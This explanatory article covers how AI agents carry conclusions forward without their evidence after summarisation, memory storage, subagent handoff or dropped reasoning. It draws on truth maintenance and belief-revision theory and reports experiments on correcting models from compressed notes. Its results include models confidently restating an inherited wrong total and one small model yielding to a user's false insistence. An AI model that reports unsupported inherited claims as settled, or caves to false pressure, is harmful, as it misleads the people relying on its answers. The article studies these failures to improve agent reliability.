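# Persistence of unverified conclusions in AI systems after context loss or summarisation

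## How AI systems come to hold conclusions without the reasons

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Much of the work people now give these systems involves far more text than that. An agent, meaning a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a file reader or a command line, may spend days on one software project. To keep it going, developers have it carry forward a shorter text in place of the full record, such as a summary, notes or database entries. The shorter text often keeps the system's conclusions but drops the material behind them. Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, treat this as a distinct failure mode, in which a conclusion remains in the context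 after the observations needed to reconsider it are gone.

A claim that reaches a later context in this way is a carried conclusion. Its source is the observations, data or reasoning the system drew it from, and its provenance is a record of where it came from, such as a link to the source.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program in which one test, `test_invoice_total`, fails. The agent notices that a function called `round_price` rounds half a cent down, and suspects that this function is the cause. It has not yet run the function by itself to check, and a table of tax rates also looks odd. Then the working text grows too long, and a summary replaces it. The summary includes the line "Root cause identified: `round_price`". The agent rewrites `round_price`, adjusts four other functions that call it, and finds that the test still fails.

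### Why long work overflows the window

A model retains nothing from one request to the next, as OpenAI explains to developers, so an application continues a conversation by sending the earlier messages again. All of that text counts against the context window, which is measured in tokens (roughly, word fragments). So does everything the model writes in reply, including any reasoning before its answer. For the coding agent, every file it opens and every test log it receives also count. Anthropic compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the huge body of text used in training.

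Context windows have grown from 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024 to a million for many of Anthropic's models in late 2026, but long tasks can still exceed them. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) ran a single agent session through 89 tasks and 80 million tokens. They kept the active text to 80,000 tokens, about 30 percent of the available window. Developers have good reasons to leave a window mostly empty. Answers get worse as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, and models recall material from the middle of a long text less reliably than material from either end, according to Du's (2026) survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*. A larger window therefore postpones the point at which a system must shorten its record, but developers may choose to shorten it earlier.

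### Compaction

Compaction replaces an agent's older working history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. When the token count passes a threshold, often between 70 and 90 percent of the context window, the software pauses the agent, has a language model summarise the transcript, and replaces the transcript with the summary. Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses a threshold of 90 percent by default. Before compacting, it warns the model to save what it needs to memory, if the model has a memory tool. UK AISI's *Compaction* documents both settings.

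An agent may recover some of the lost material. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code re-reads the most recently modified files, up to five, right after compaction, but for a file of more than 5,000 tokens it restores only the path. The coding agent in our example might recover the text of `round_price` this way, but not the two test logs or its passing doubt about the tax table, unless the summary mentioned them.

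Semenov and Dorofeev describe the loss as one of causal structure. In the full transcript, a tool call produced an output, the output informed a decision, and the decision led to an action. A prose summary turns this into a narrative and drops the record of what each step was based on. They also argue that an agent cannot detect a summary's errors from the summary alone. They are arguing for a rival method of their own, but this second point is hard to dispute. If the only text left is "root cause identified", the agent cannot tell from it that nobody ran the function.

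*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text survives when four open-weight models summarise histories of different lengths. The average summary grew from 981 tokens for an input of about 2,000 to 3,015 for an input of 98,000, so it fell from 48 percent of the input's length to 3 percent. Asking for a "very detailed" summary barely changed this. The team also ran the same compaction ten times on identical input and scored how similar the summaries were in meaning, with 1 being identical. For the largest model, the average similarity fell from 0.83 at 4,000 tokens to 0.62 at 96,000, so whether the words "not yet tested" survive may differ from run to run. The histories were encyclopedia questions and long dialogues, and the models were modest compared with the commercial ones of late 2026, so the exact figures may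 not transfer to a coding agent. Audits of real agents' summaries examine what the surviving text contains.

With some services, even the developer cannot read the compacted context. OpenAI's server-side compaction returns an encrypted item that carries forward earlier state and reasoning, and OpenAI does not intend people to read it.

### Memory stores and notes

A memory store is text kept outside the context window, which the system retrieves in later steps or sessions. A model often fills it by extracting short facts from past interactions. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the store ends up with a single undated entry that the user prefers day before month. For the coding agent, the entry might be "`test_invoice_total` fails because of `round_price`".

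Du writes the process as an update rule, Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ), in which the new memory M depends on the old memory, the input x, the agent's action a, the resulting observation o and any reward signal r. The agent then chooses its next action based on its goals, the new input and what it reads from M. If the observation is a test log, it can affect later actions only through what U wrote to memory, unless the agent runs the test again. Du notes that one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps.

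Retrieval can further separate conclusions from their reasons. Many stores look up entries by similarity of meaning, so they can miss an entry that records a cause but doesn't resemble the query. A search for the invoice test could return the entry about `round_price` but miss one that mentions the tax table.

Agents also write notes on purpose. A handoff note is a short text that one agent or context writes for the one that continues its work. Claude Code loads its saved memory before the user types anything, so tomorrow's session would contain the line about `round_price` before the agent had opened any files. This is mostly a benefit. Du describes a debugging assistant that has no memory and so retries on Monday the fix that crashed the build on Friday. But a note that keeps an agent from repeating a failed approach can also keep it from checking whether the note is right.

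### Handoff between agents

A lead agent can delegate part of a job to a subagent, a second model instance with its own context window. In Claude Code, the subagent does the reading, and the lead agent receives only a summary and a little metadata. Semenov and Dorofeev describe a related system, Context-Folding, in which the main thread stays near 8,000 tokens while the agent works through more than 100,000 in side branches.

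Compaction removes evidence that a session once had, but a lead agent that receives a conclusion from a subagent never had the evidence. If a subagent reports that `round_price` is the cause, the lead agent has the report but not the test log. It may also have many such reports to combine. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a model that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents.

### Reasoning removed between turns

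Evidence can also disappear within a single conversation, even without summarisation. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and the application may not send that reasoning back on the next turn. The model would then have its earlier reply, "I'll fix `round_price`", but not its earlier thought that the tax table might be to blame.

Commercial defaults for retaining reasoning changed during 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, shows inputs and outputs carrying over between the steps of a conversation while the reasoning is dropped. From GPT-5.6 onward, the default is to keep the available reasoning from all turns, though OpenAI's *Model guidance* still advises limiting it to the current turn when earlier reasoning is no longer relevant. Anthropic made a similar change, and its *Preserved thinking* explains that newer Claude models can use earlier reasoning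 if the application returns it unaltered. Reasoning can still be lost when the model changes. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, so the service omits it without raising an error, and Opus answers from the rest of the conversation.

In the spring of 2026, a bug in Claude Code accidentally deleted the agent's earlier reasoning during sessions. On March 26 Anthropic had released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after an hour's pause. The bug caused it to clear the reasoning on every later turn as well. Anthropic wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the agent kept working, but "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its course. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool until the company fixed the bug on April 10. Another change also lowered quality during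 part of this period, so the size of the bug's effect can't be determined from the complaints.

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how developers can also set rules that remove tool results. Such a rule deletes the test logs but leaves the agent's sentence about them unchanged.

### Four ways the same line can be wrong

Suppose "Root cause identified: `round_price`" is false when a later context reads it. Several quite different histories could lie behind it.

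The agent may never have checked its conclusion. It may have read the function, found the explanation convincing, and written "this is the cause" without running anything. In that case the summary matches the transcript. The agent's mistake came before any context was lost, and the loss only hides the fact that no test was run.

A note can also become outdated even if the agent did check the claim. Suppose the agent ran `round_price` in isolation, confirmed the error, and saved a note. Overnight a colleague corrected the function, and the test now fails for some other reason. The note's claim had good support when the agent saved it, but it is no longer true. A more careful summariser would not have helped, but a date on the note might have.

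In a third history, the agent wrote "probably `round_price`, not checked", and the summariser changed this to "identified", dropping the hedge, the words that marked the claim as uncertain. The agent was right to be unsure, and the summariser introduced the error.

The agent may also never have reached the conclusion. The transcript may only list `round_price` among a dozen files the agent opened, and the summariser may have added a diagnosis to produce a short, coherent account. Semenov and Dorofeev regard this kind of invention as a known hazard of summarising under length pressure. They consider it ill-timed because compaction runs when the agent has the least room left to notice and repair a mistake.

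The same words appear in the later context in all four cases, but the cases need different repairs. Faithful summaries would prevent the lost hedge and the invented diagnosis, but would preserve the unchecked claim. A provenance link helps in more cases. In the system that Zheng and colleagues built, each stored fact or hypothesis can include the number of the step whose output supports it. If an agent blames a configuration at step 6 and meets a new failure at step 24, it can retrieve the original output and reconsider. The labels "fact" and "hypothesis" record how the agent currently treats a claim, and Zheng and colleagues say explicitly that these labels do not certify the claim as true.

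### Why systems discard reasons anyway

Most of an agent's reasons are never needed again. Once the agent has saved an edit, the file records the result, and keeping the reasoning that led to it makes every later request longer and more expensive. Old reasoning can also distract the model from its current task, or mislead it when the goals or assumptions behind that reasoning have changed.

Some evidence suggests that a selective record works better than a complete one. On MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, Du reports that agents with active memory completed over 80 percent of tasks, compared with roughly 45 percent for agents that relied on a long context alone. Zheng and colleagues tested an agent on 150 software repairs. It solved 80.0 percent when the evidence behind finished work stayed out of the prompt, so most repairs did not need that evidence,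 but it solved 86.9 percent when the system could bring the evidence back.

Speed is a less clear reason to summarise, because models run faster with shorter contexts but take time to write the summaries. In trials by Cim and colleagues, a small model that compacted its history every 16,000 tokens spent 62 percent of its running time on compaction.

### Calibration and abstention

The harm from a lost hedge is easiest to see with numbers. Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Say a coding agent has made 100 diagnoses. For 40 of them it ran the suspect function and is 95 percent confident in each diagnosis; 38 are correct. For the other 60 it has only a suspicion and is 50 percent confident in each; 30 are correct. The agent is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and 68 of its 100 diagnoses are right.

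Suppose a summariser writes "root cause identified" for 100 diagnoses, of which 68 are correct. If the AI system that continues from the summary treats each diagnosis as 95 percent certain, it will overestimate the number of correct diagnoses as 95.

Suppose an agent has 100 diagnoses from earlier work. It tested 40, of which 38 are correct, and merely suspects the other 60, of which 30 are correct. A correct fix saves one hour and a wrong one wastes three, so acting on a diagnosis is worthwhile only if the chance that it is right exceeds 75 percent. If the agent still has its original confidence levels, it acts on the 40 it tested, abstains (declines to act for lack of support) on the other 60, and saves a net 32 hours (38 saved, 6 wasted). If it acts on all 100, it loses a net 28 hours. Telling the agent that only 68 percent of its diagnoses are correct restores calibration on average,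 but because 68 is below 75, the agent should then abstain on all of them, including the 38 good fixes it had already tested. A general warning cannot separate the tested diagnoses from the guesses once they are all worded the same way.

### Kept, checked, corrected

Comparing a summary with its transcript shows whether a claim survives into the later context, and in what wording. Finding out whether the agent checks the claim before building on it requires observing its behaviour, for instance whether the coding agent runs `round_price` in isolation before editing the four functions that depend on it. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 as "more willing to question inherited conclusions" than its predecessors, though the product page gives no measurement of this. A third question is whether the agent can correct a wrong claim, along with the work it has already built on it.

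A good result on one of these questions guarantees little about the others. An agent may keep a false claim without harm because it always reruns the test. It may also accept a correction about `round_price` but leave the four altered functions as they are. Some corrections also require information that may no longer exist. The coding agent can always rerun its function, but an assistant whose only record of a customer's phone call is the note "customer agreed to the new terms" has no way to check whether the note is right.

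## What theory says can be corrected once the reasons are gone

Decades before language models, AI researchers built truth maintenance systems, which are programs that store conclusions together with the reasons for them. A separate problem solver draws the inferences, and the truth maintenance system records what each inference depended on. Jon Doyle published an influential design in 1979, and his *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) gives a simplified account of it.

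### Programs that stored their reasons

Doyle's system holds a set of beliefs and a set of reasons. Each reason has the form (I, O, c), meaning that the system accepts c if it accepts everything on list I and nothing on list O. If O is empty, the reason is an ordinary inference. If O has entries, the system can adopt c as an assumption and keep it until it accepts one of those entries.

Take the coding agent that blamed `round_price` for a failing invoice test, and suppose it had such a system. It holds three beliefs:

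- T: the tax table is correct.
- R: `round_price` causes the failure.
- F: the four functions that call `round_price` need changing.

The recorded reasons are ({}, {E}, T), ({T}, {}, R) and ({R}, {}, F), where E is "the tax table contains an error". At first the agent has no evidence for E, so the system accepts T by default, R because of T, and F because of R. When the agent finds a wrong rate in the table and adds E, the reason for T no longer applies, so the system withdraws T, then R, then F. The agent doesn't have to work out that a wrong tax rate bears on four rounding functions.

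When the system withdraws R, it has lost its reason to blame `round_price` but has not declared R false. If the agent had also run the function in isolation and seen a wrong result, it would have recorded a second reason for R, and the system would have kept both R and F. Doyle's system keeps a belief as long as at least one noncircular argument supports it, so it would withdraw two notes that cite only each other.

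The system does not interpret the beliefs it stores, so the problem solver has to identify which ones contradict each other. Only then can the system trace the contradiction back to an assumption and retract it. The system also does not check the reasons it receives, so a bad inference with a properly recorded reason stays in place until someone challenges the inference or its premises. Recording reasons makes errors easier to remove but does not make them less common.

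*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, so R and F would both have the label {T}. When a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the system records it as a "nogood" set and stops relying on that combination. Doyle's system has to update its single current set of beliefs to try out a rival assumption, while de Kleer's can work out the consequences of "the tax table is wrong" and "the rounding is wrong" side by side. One use was finding faults in electronic circuits, where the assumptions are that the individual components work.

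Keeping such records also saved computation. In a small search problem that de Kleer works through, testing every combination takes 24 demanding calculations. Simple backtracking takes 14, but eight of those repeat results the program had already obtained and erased.

### Beliefs without a history

Doyle contrasts this approach with the AGM theory, which ignores how a belief arose. The theory is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It usually represents an agent's beliefs as a logically closed set of sentences, which contains everything that follows from it. Expansion adds a sentence, contraction removes one, and revision adds one while keeping the set consistent. To revise a set K by a sentence α, the agent first removes its negation, ¬α, and then adds α, so K ∔ α = (K ∸ ¬α) + α. Throughout, the agent should give up as little as it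 can.

A logically closed set of beliefs does not record which beliefs an agent learned directly and which it inferred. Doyle discusses an example from Gärdenfors in which one agent believes "it is raining" and "if it rains, Oscar wears his hat", and infers that Oscar is wearing his hat. A second agent believes the same two sentences but has also seen the hat. Their closed sets are identical. If both agents then learn that they were wrong about the rain, the first should drop its belief about the hat and the second should keep it, but the closed sets give no basis for treating them differently.

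One solution is to store a belief base, a smaller set of sentences from which the agent's other beliefs follow. If the base holds only the sentences that the agent took as given, the first agent's base omits the sentence about the hat and the second's includes it. Removing the sentence about the rain then gives the right answer for each agent.

AGM theorists have another solution, epistemic entrenchment, which ranks sentences by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing the hat, "if he is wearing it, it is raining" should rank above "if it isn't raining, he is wearing it anyway". With that ranking, an agent who stops believing it is raining also stops believing Oscar is wearing the hat. Gärdenfors concluded that a ranking can supply most of what recorded reasons supply. Doyle replies that someone has to keep the ranking up to date. If it contains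 everything in the reasons, updating it should take about as much work as updating the reasons.

Del Val (1994), in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, proved the two theories mathematically equivalent. This is little help to an agent working from a summary, because it would need recorded reasons or a ranking of its beliefs to use either theory, and a plain list of findings contains neither.

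Language-model agents raise a further difficulty. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that their beliefs may be spread across stored notes, retrieved text, summaries and the model's parameters, and that only some of these are explicit sentences. An agent could delete "root cause: `round_price`" from its notes and later read the same claim in a summary.

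### Harman's case for forgetting reasons

The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought it sensible for people not to store the reasons for their beliefs. Feldman (1989) summarises his argument in a review of Harman's *Change in View* (1986). A foundations theory, in Harman's sense, requires people to keep track of their original justifications and to abandon any belief whose justification has been lost. People generally can't remember their justifications, so the theory would have them abandon most of what they believe. Trying to remember them would also clutter their minds with information they don't need. Harman prefers a coherence theory, on which people should give up a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good.

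Harman could cite experiments in which people kept beliefs after the evidence for them had been discredited. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, told students that they had succeeded or failed at an unfamiliar task, then explained that the feedback had been random. The students' impressions of themselves could persist even after this explanation. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, used two invented case studies that linked risk-taking to success or failure as a firefighter. The beliefs people formed could persist after they learned that the cases were fictitious.

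Doyle reports Harman's interpretation that people do not record which beliefs rest on which, so they cannot tell when new evidence undermines an old belief. That is plausible as psychology, but it does not justify the habit. The students still believed something about themselves after the experimenters had explained that the evidence for it was worthless.

Doyle grants that truth maintenance systems don't reason the way people do, but doubts that this counts against them. Most such work was meant to produce useful programs, and people may prefer a program that reasons differently from them if they get better results with it.

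Gärdenfors had also objected that "it is intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs." He added that justifications seldom fail, so most beliefs stay justified even if no one recorded the reasons for them. Doyle replies that Gärdenfors does not analyse how much work the tracking takes. With ordinary inferences, updating Doyle's system takes time at worst proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved, and typically much less. With assumptions of the "unless E" kind, the worst case is exponential, as it is for revision with a fixed entrenchment ranking.

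The claim that justifications seldom fail is empirical, and whether it holds depends on the work. It may well hold for an adult's beliefs about geography, but it is less likely to hold for an agent in the middle of a debugging task, since much of that job is overturning its own earlier guesses.

Clutter is the stronger worry for an agent with a limited context window. But Harman's principle says only that one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities. Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022) note in *In Defense of Clutter* that Harman used it against the idea that people ought to believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. Most of those consequences are useless, whereas a test log is useful when an agent is about to act on the diagnosis it supports. The agent needn't keep the log in view, though. Doyle observes that recording a reason does not commit a program to using it.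 Similarly, the system of Zheng and colleagues leaves old outputs out of the prompt until the agent asks for them.

### Forgotten evidence

Suppose a woman read years ago in a good encyclopedia that nitrogen boils at about minus 196°C. She remembers the figure but has forgotten the encyclopedia. Most people would say she is still justified in believing it, but it is hard to say what now justifies her belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* similarly notes that having seen an event in the past does not entirely explain knowing about it in the present.

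This is the problem of forgotten evidence, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* lists next to the problem of forgotten defeat. Suppose a second woman heard the same figure from a friend who was guessing. She had good reason to doubt it, but has since forgotten both the friend and the doubt. The two women now hold the same belief, and neither can give a reason for it. If justification depends only on their present states of mind, it is hard to explain why one woman's belief would be justified and the other's would not.

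A theory that bases justification on a belief's history can distinguish the two women, because it holds that memory preserves whatever justification a belief had to begin with. But neither woman can use such a theory to decide what to do, because neither can inspect her own past. An agent that reads "root cause identified" has the same problem, because it cannot inspect how that conclusion was reached.

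Epistemic conservatism is the view that holding a belief is itself some reason to keep holding it, as long as nothing defeats it. On this view, the first woman's belief is justified without any appeal to the encyclopedia, and people don't have to recheck everything they know. In Harman's strong version, a person may continue to accept a belief fully unless there is a special reason not to.

Critics complain that conservatism favours whichever belief was formed first. Feldman later used the case of a detective who has narrowed a crime down to two suspects, Lefty and Righty, with equally good evidence against each. If the detective heard the evidence against Lefty first and concluded then that Lefty did it, conservatism seems to let the detective keep believing it. The philosopher Kevin McCain has replied that a properly stated conservatism does not have this result, because equally good reasons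 for the opposite conclusion defeat the belief, and the detective should suspend judgement.

McCain's reply works for a detective who still has both files. A detective who has only the note "Lefty did it" has no evidence to weigh against the case for Righty, and so cannot tell whether the two cases are equally strong.

Feldman's own position in the 1989 review lies between Harman's and the foundations theory. He argues that a belief that has lost its original justification may have acquired a new one. Feldman no longer knew why he had first believed that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had corrected him lately. If he believed that next Sunday would be sunny for a family picnic, but had neither a forecast nor a good record with such beliefs, his belief would be unjustified.

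Feldman's proposal suits an agent's notes because it relies on a record that an agent could have, of how often notes of a given kind turn out to be right. If most of the diagnoses in a store have been right, that gives some support to the next one.

Doyle shows that conservatism can be written as a recorded reason: ({}, {"R has been directly challenged"}, R), or "keep R until someone directly challenges it". This rule can fail for carried conclusions because it requires a direct challenge. News of a wrong tax rate challenges T, the belief that the tax table is correct. If the agent has lost the link from T to R, the news does not count as a challenge to R, and the agent goes on blaming `round_price`. Harman's advice to drop a belief when its reasons prove bad has the same problem, since an agent that doesn't know its reasons cannot find out that they were bad.

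### What a summary can tell its reader

*Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss in terms of probability. Let s be the true state of the task, which the agent never sees directly. In this example, s is the defect that makes the test fail. Let h be the full history of the agent's observations and actions, and m the summary made from it. With the full history, the agent could hold the belief P(s | h), the probability of each possible defect given that history. After compaction, it has only P(s | m).

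The summariser sees the history and not the defect itself, so the information flows along a chain, s → h → m. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(s; m) ≤ I(s; h),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However well someone writes the summary, it cannot reveal more about the defect than the history did. A summary that sounds surer than the transcript is no better informed.

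Liu and colleagues also write the summary-based belief as a mixture:

P(s | m) = Σₕ P(s | h) P(h | m).

The reader of a summary has to average over every history that could have produced it. For the agent with 40 tested diagnoses and 60 hunches, all recorded as "root cause identified", that average is 68 percent. The reader can't recover the separate figures for the two groups by studying the wording more carefully.

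The inequality still allows a summary to keep everything that matters, for example when the only remaining question is whether a file exists and the summary answers it. It concerns the information a text contains, not how well a model uses it, so a model that reads long histories badly may still do better with a short summary. It also stops applying once the agent makes a new observation. An agent that reruns `round_price` can then know more than the old transcript contained.

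### What a memory must keep for a correction to work

Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, asks what a memory needs for someone to correct it later. In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. A note wrongly lists the pens subtotal as $27, so the model gets a total of $55. Someone later says that the pens subtotal is wrong but doesn't give the right figure.

If the memory contains the items and prices, the correction is easy. Nine pens at $2 cost $18, the notebooks cost $28, and the total is $46. If the memory contains only "the total is $55", the system can't recalculate the total.

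Kwon calls a memory a re-derivation basis if it meets two conditions. The reader must be able to compute the right answer from it using operations they can actually carry out, and applying the corrected step to it must give the corrected answer. The bare total, 55, meets neither condition. Someone could define a function that turns 55 into 46, but only by already knowing that the answer is 46. The reader also can't redo the pens calculation from 55, because the quantity and price are gone. Kwon calls the bare answer a "fixed point" of correction because correction leaves it unchanged.

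How much a memory needs depends on how much the correction supplies.

| What the memory keeps | Told "the pens subtotal is wrong" | Told "the pens come to $18" |
|---|---|---|
| Total $55 | Can withdraw the total, cannot replace it | Can withdraw the total, cannot replace it |
| Pens $27, total $55 | Can withdraw the total, cannot replace it | 55 − 27 + 18 = $46 |
| 7 notebooks at $4, 9 pens at $2 | 28 + 18 = $46 | 28 + 18 = $46 |

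Withdrawing a conclusion takes less information than replacing it. A truth maintenance system needs only the link between a conclusion and its assumption to withdraw the conclusion. In the shopping example, the link is obvious from the correction, since the total presumably includes the pens. In the example with `round_price` and the tax table, nobody would guess the link from the conclusion alone.

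Even an honestly reported probability can fail Kwon's second condition. Suppose an agent began at even odds and is now 90 percent confident that `round_price` is to blame. It may have one test log that is nine times as likely if the diagnosis is right as if it is wrong, or two independent logs that are each three times as likely. If one log turns out to come from an old version of the program, the agent should fall to 50 percent in the first case and 75 percent in the second. An agent that kept only the 90 percent figure could not tell which correction to make.

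Kwon also predicts that a more capable model should have the greatest advantage when a memory keeps some of the basis for a conclusion and the model reading it has to reconstruct the rest. If none of the basis survives, even a capable model has nothing to reconstruct it from, and if all of it survives and is easy to find, a weak model can do the calculation.

The definition fits arithmetic better than it fits most of the conclusions agents reach. A test log does not determine a single diagnosis, and two competent engineers may read the same log differently. For such conclusions, a weaker requirement is more realistic, namely that a later reader has enough of the source to judge again. Sometimes the agent can fetch that source from outside the memory, for example by opening a file or rerunning a test.

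### Combining uncertain conclusions

Uncertainty that seems tolerable in one conclusion can become serious when a plan depends on several. Suppose an agent is preparing to move a company's billing to a new server. Its notes list three conclusions as facts: last night's backup is complete, no other program reads the old database, and the new server has the right time zone. When the agent first reached these conclusions, each was 70 percent likely to be true, independently of the others.

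The plan needs all three conclusions to be true, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 percent. An agent that trusts its notes sees no weakness in the plan, although there is nearly a two-in-three chance that at least one conclusion is false. With the original percentages, the agent could see that checking was worthwhile. Confirming one conclusion would raise the chance that all three are true to 49 percent, and confirming two would raise it to 70 percent.

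The chance that all three conclusions are true depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. If the conclusions all rested on a single assumption and were true or false together, the chance would be 70 percent. If their errors tended not to coincide, it could be as low as 10 percent. So an agent that kept the percentages but lost the sources would not know how to combine them. De Kleer's labels would help, because they show which conclusions share an assumption.

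### What a model does with an unsupported claim

P(s | m) is the belief an ideal reader would form from a summary, but a language model may not form the same belief. It may treat "identified" as near certainty when 68 percent would be right, or give too little weight to a sound note.

The definitions also don't determine how a model will respond to a correction. If a model remembers only "$55" and is told that the pens subtotal is wrong, it could decline to answer, repeat $55, invent a new total or ask for the receipt. The definitions only rule out calculating $46 from what it has. Kwon treats the loss of information as a consequence of the definitions and the model's response as something to measure, and found that some models abstain while others return the old figure. Whether an agent that could rerun `round_price` would do so also has to be tested by experiment.

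## Experiments that remove the evidence and then point out the error

Kwon ran the shopping problem and dozens of others on real models. The experiments show whether, after a correction, a model that kept only the $55 abstains or repeats it, and whether it recovers when the note includes the prices instead.

### From a false subtotal to a new session

Each trial starts from a problem with one right answer, such as the $46 bill for notebooks and pens. The opening message also includes the false pens subtotal of $27, which leads the model to answer $55. Up to eight more messages then use the wrong figure without recalculating it, so the model builds up a history of treating it as correct.

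A program then replaces the whole conversation with a short note and starts a new session. The model sees only the note and a correction that identifies the pens subtotal as the mistake without giving the right figure. Kwon counts a recovery only when the model answers exactly 46, so nobody has to judge the answers.

The program fills in a template to produce one of three notes. Under heavy compression, the conclusion-only note contains only a reminder that the model concluded the total was $55. The source-first note lists the items and prices but not the total. The padded note is the conclusion-only note plus irrelevant filler, which makes it at least as long as the source-first note. All three have the same character limit.

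Kwon wrote 32 shopping problems and 32 logic puzzles, about seating orders and the like. The main comparison used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and Grok 4.3, one of xAI's strongest models at the time. On the shopping problems, they recovered the right total in these shares of trials:

| Note in the new session | Llama 3.1 8B | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | 0% | 0% |
| Conclusion plus filler | 0% | 0% |
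| Items and prices, no total | 99% | 100% |

The zeros are almost guaranteed once the prices are gone. The padded note rules out the possibility that longer notes simply work better. The bottom row did need an experiment because a model given the prices might still have stuck to $55.

Llama often stuck to its answer when it had more of the conversation. With the lightest compression, the note contained the prices, the false $27 and the $55, and Llama recovered only 61 percent of the time. For eight of the problems, Kwon also left some conversations whole and corrected the model in the same session. When the correction named the pens, Llama recovered in 79 percent of trials after one follow-up message and 50 percent after eight. When the correction was only a vague request to recheck, it recovered in 42 percent after one message and 4 percent after eight. Inserting unrelated text before the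 vague correction raised recovery from 17 to 50 percent, so the failures came from anchoring on the earlier answer rather than from losing the prices.

The source is therefore necessary for recovery but may not be enough, at least for a small model. Leaving the old conclusion out of the note removed most of this problem. Llama recovered in 95 percent of trials when a heavily compressed note kept both the prices and the $55, and in 100 percent when Kwon left the $55 out. Two stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, recovered every time with either note.

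### Vague, false and hostile corrections

Users rarely identify the exact step that went wrong, but this made little difference when the model had a source-first note. Asking "are you sure?" was enough to make Llama, Sonnet and Opus recalculate correctly in every trial. Llama and Grok also gave the right total when told that the error was in a part of the sum that was actually correct.

In other trials, the user insisted on a wrong total. Sonnet and Opus kept to the right total when the user claimed to have double-checked the wrong one, and when the user repeated the wrong one over four messages. Llama gave in to the repeated claim every time, although its own note listed the prices. When the user supplied made-up calculations for the wrong total, Llama resisted in 27 percent of trials, Sonnet in 90 percent and Opus in all of them.

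When the note contains only the conclusion, the answer can be corrected only by supplying the right total. Llama and Sonnet accepted the supplied total in every trial. Opus accepted it in only 22 percent of trials and otherwise declined to answer. Declining was reasonable, because Opus had two conflicting totals and no evidence for either, though Kwon counts it as a partial failure to accept a correction.

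### An old answer compared with no answer

To test the claim in the paper's subtitle, *A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One*, Kwon kept the shopping problem and the correction the same but replaced the conclusion-only note with a blank one. The model could reply in prose and say that it lacked the information. In a further test, it had to reply through a form whose answer field accepted only a number, as many software tools require.

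| Model | Wrong answers, blank note | Wrong answers, conclusion-only note | Repeats the old total when a number is mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 3% | 86% | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 93% | not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 57% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 17% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 85% |

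In prose, the conclusion-only note was worse than a blank one for four models and made no difference to the other four, which abstained with both. Kwon observes that the split follows the developer, with all the OpenAI and Anthropic models abstaining. Size does not explain it, because GPT-4o mini is a small model and also abstained. GPT-4o mini's result is a little uncertain, though, since the paper gives its rate of wrong answers as 0 percent in the main table and 29 percent in a footnote.

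Grok repeated the old total whenever it answered, but more than half of the wrong answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were new numbers. An old figure seems to make those two models more likely to guess in general.

The mandatory field removed the protection that abstaining had given. GPT-5.4, which never gave a wrong total in prose, entered the old one in 72 percent of trials. With a blank note and the same field, no model entered the old total. A model that must enter a number and can see only one total will tend to use it, while a model with no total has to make one up. Both numbers are wrong, but the inherited one may do more damage because it agrees with earlier work that used the same figure, so later steps are less likely to expose it. Sonnet entered the old total in every trial where it had one, but refused to invent a number in half of the blank-note trials, even though the field was mandatory.

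An optional field would avoid much of this. When the form also accepted "INSUFFICIENT", the OpenAI and Anthropic models abstained every time, and Grok's wrong answers fell from 57 percent to zero. Llama's wrong answers rose from 17 to 48 percent, because in prose it had often hedged without giving a number. How often a model abstains in a chat window may therefore be a poor guide to how often it abstains inside a piece of software.

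### Bookings and exchanges

MultiWOZ is a collection of conversations in which people book trains, taxis and restaurants. Kwon took 30 conversations in which the user stated a time, then changed the confirmation to give a wrong time. The models never recovered the right time from a note that kept only the false confirmation. When the note kept the user's own words, Llama recovered the time in 46 percent of trials, Sonnet in 68 percent and Opus in 97 percent. Llama's errors were mainly on indirect requests, such as leaving after 16:15. When the user had asked for an exact time, Llama recovered it in 96 percent of trials.

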